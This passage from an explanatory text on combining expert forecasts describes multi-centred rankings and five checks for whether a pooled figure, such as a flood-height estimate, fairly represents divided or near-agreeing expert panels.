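Zanetti therefore wants rankings with more than one centre. With a single centre, the smallest range that covers both estimates runs from 4.75 to 6.1, as if the experts found the values in the middle just as believable. With two centres, each estimate has its own narrow range, which widens separately as the required confidence rises. The philosopher Joe Roussos calls the resulting sets "gappy". For the flood panel, the inner ranges might cover floods within half a metre of 2 or 6 metres, and the next ranges might cover floods within a metre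 of either.

The Italian example illustrates the format better than it shows that the average was wrong. Zanetti assumes the equal trust and infers the ranking from the experts' scores for the models. If the developers ranked the models by test performance alone, the leading estimates would be about 6.2 and 7, and the next level would reach down to about 4.5. A yearly rate of 5.4 is also possible, unlike a half-clear lake, which both camps of ecologists rule out.

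Zanetti also notes that the ranking would look the same whether every expert was undecided between the two models or half the panel believed in each. A labelled pool of individual answers would show the difference. Because the ranking has no weights, Bayes' rule can't update it directly when a new earthquake catalogue favours one model. The ranking suits experts who can say which estimates they trust most but have no good basis for percentages.

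### Checking a pooled figure

Readers often see only a pooled figure. If they can obtain the individual answers, they can test the pooled figure without knowing much about the subject. The table applies five checks to the flood camps and to two hydrologists who nearly agree, with means of 3.8 and 4.2 metres and standard deviations of 0.5 metres. Both panels have a pooled mean of 4 metres.

| Check | Flood camps | Hydrologists who nearly agree |
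|---|---|---|
| Plot the answers | Two separate peaks | Two overlapping curves |
| Chance of more than 5 metres, linear and logarithmic pools | 48.9% and 2.3% | 3.1% and 2.3% |
| Same chance if one side is dropped | Almost 0 or 97.7% | 0.8% or 5.5% |
| Same chance as one side's weight goes from 25% to 75% | 24% to 73% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| Highest probability any expert gives to 3 to 5 metres | 2.3% | 94% |

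One option is to plot each expert's answer. Two or more clusters separated by a gap wider than the experts' own ranges are a bad sign for pooling. Readers can then look for what the experts in each cluster have in common. Very small probabilities are worth plotting on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, since the AI forecasts looked different on each.

**One option is to compare the linear and logarithmic pools.** The result is bad if they differ enough to change the conclusion, such as 10% against 1.7% for AI catastrophe. A match doesn't prove that the experts agree, because evenly opposed camps also produce one. The reader also needs to know what the numbers mean. Tammet and colleagues describe a rule that turns 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.86, which is correct if the first two are the chances of separate, independent events, either of which would produce the outcome.

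The reader can test the pooled answer by removing one whole camp, meaning everyone who uses the same model, since removing one member of a large camp will change little. It is a bad sign if the answer then crosses a level that matters to the reader. Expert AE5 was a camp of one with this kind of influence at the Portsmouth nuclear site.

Readers can test the pooled figure by trying every weighting that a sensible person might defend. If the answer rises almost in step with one camp's weight, as the flood panel's does, the pooled figure mostly reflects how much the analyst trusted that camp. A median that jumps after a small change in the weights is also a bad sign.

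When experts forecast a quantity, the reader can check whether any of them gives more than a small probability to a range around the pooled mean. If none does, the mean poorly describes what any of them expects. For a yes-or-no event, it matters less if no expert holds the pooled probability, because an undecided reader may have good reason to hold it.

Readers can check whether the pool preserves what the experts agreed on. If all the experts think two events are independent, for example, a reader can compare the pool's probability that both happen with the product of its probabilities for each. A gap like the drought and instability panel's may reflect real doubt about which expert is right. The gap is a problem if the analyst can't explain it that way, or if someone uses it to predict what an intervention would do. Readers can't run this check if the analyst published only a separate pool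 for each event.

A single pooled distribution is adequate if the experts' answers form one cluster, at least some experts find the middle believable, and no reasonable change to the pooling rule, the weights or the expert panel would alter the reader's conclusion. If the reader needs the probability that several events happen together, the pool must also preserve the relationships between events that the experts agree on, or the analyst must explain why it doesn't.

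A pool can pass these checks for one question and fail them for another. For the hydrologists who nearly agree, 4 metres is a good summary of how high they expect the river to rise. But one of them thinks a flood above 5 metres is almost seven times as likely as the other does, so a town planning a 5-metre wall should see both probabilities.
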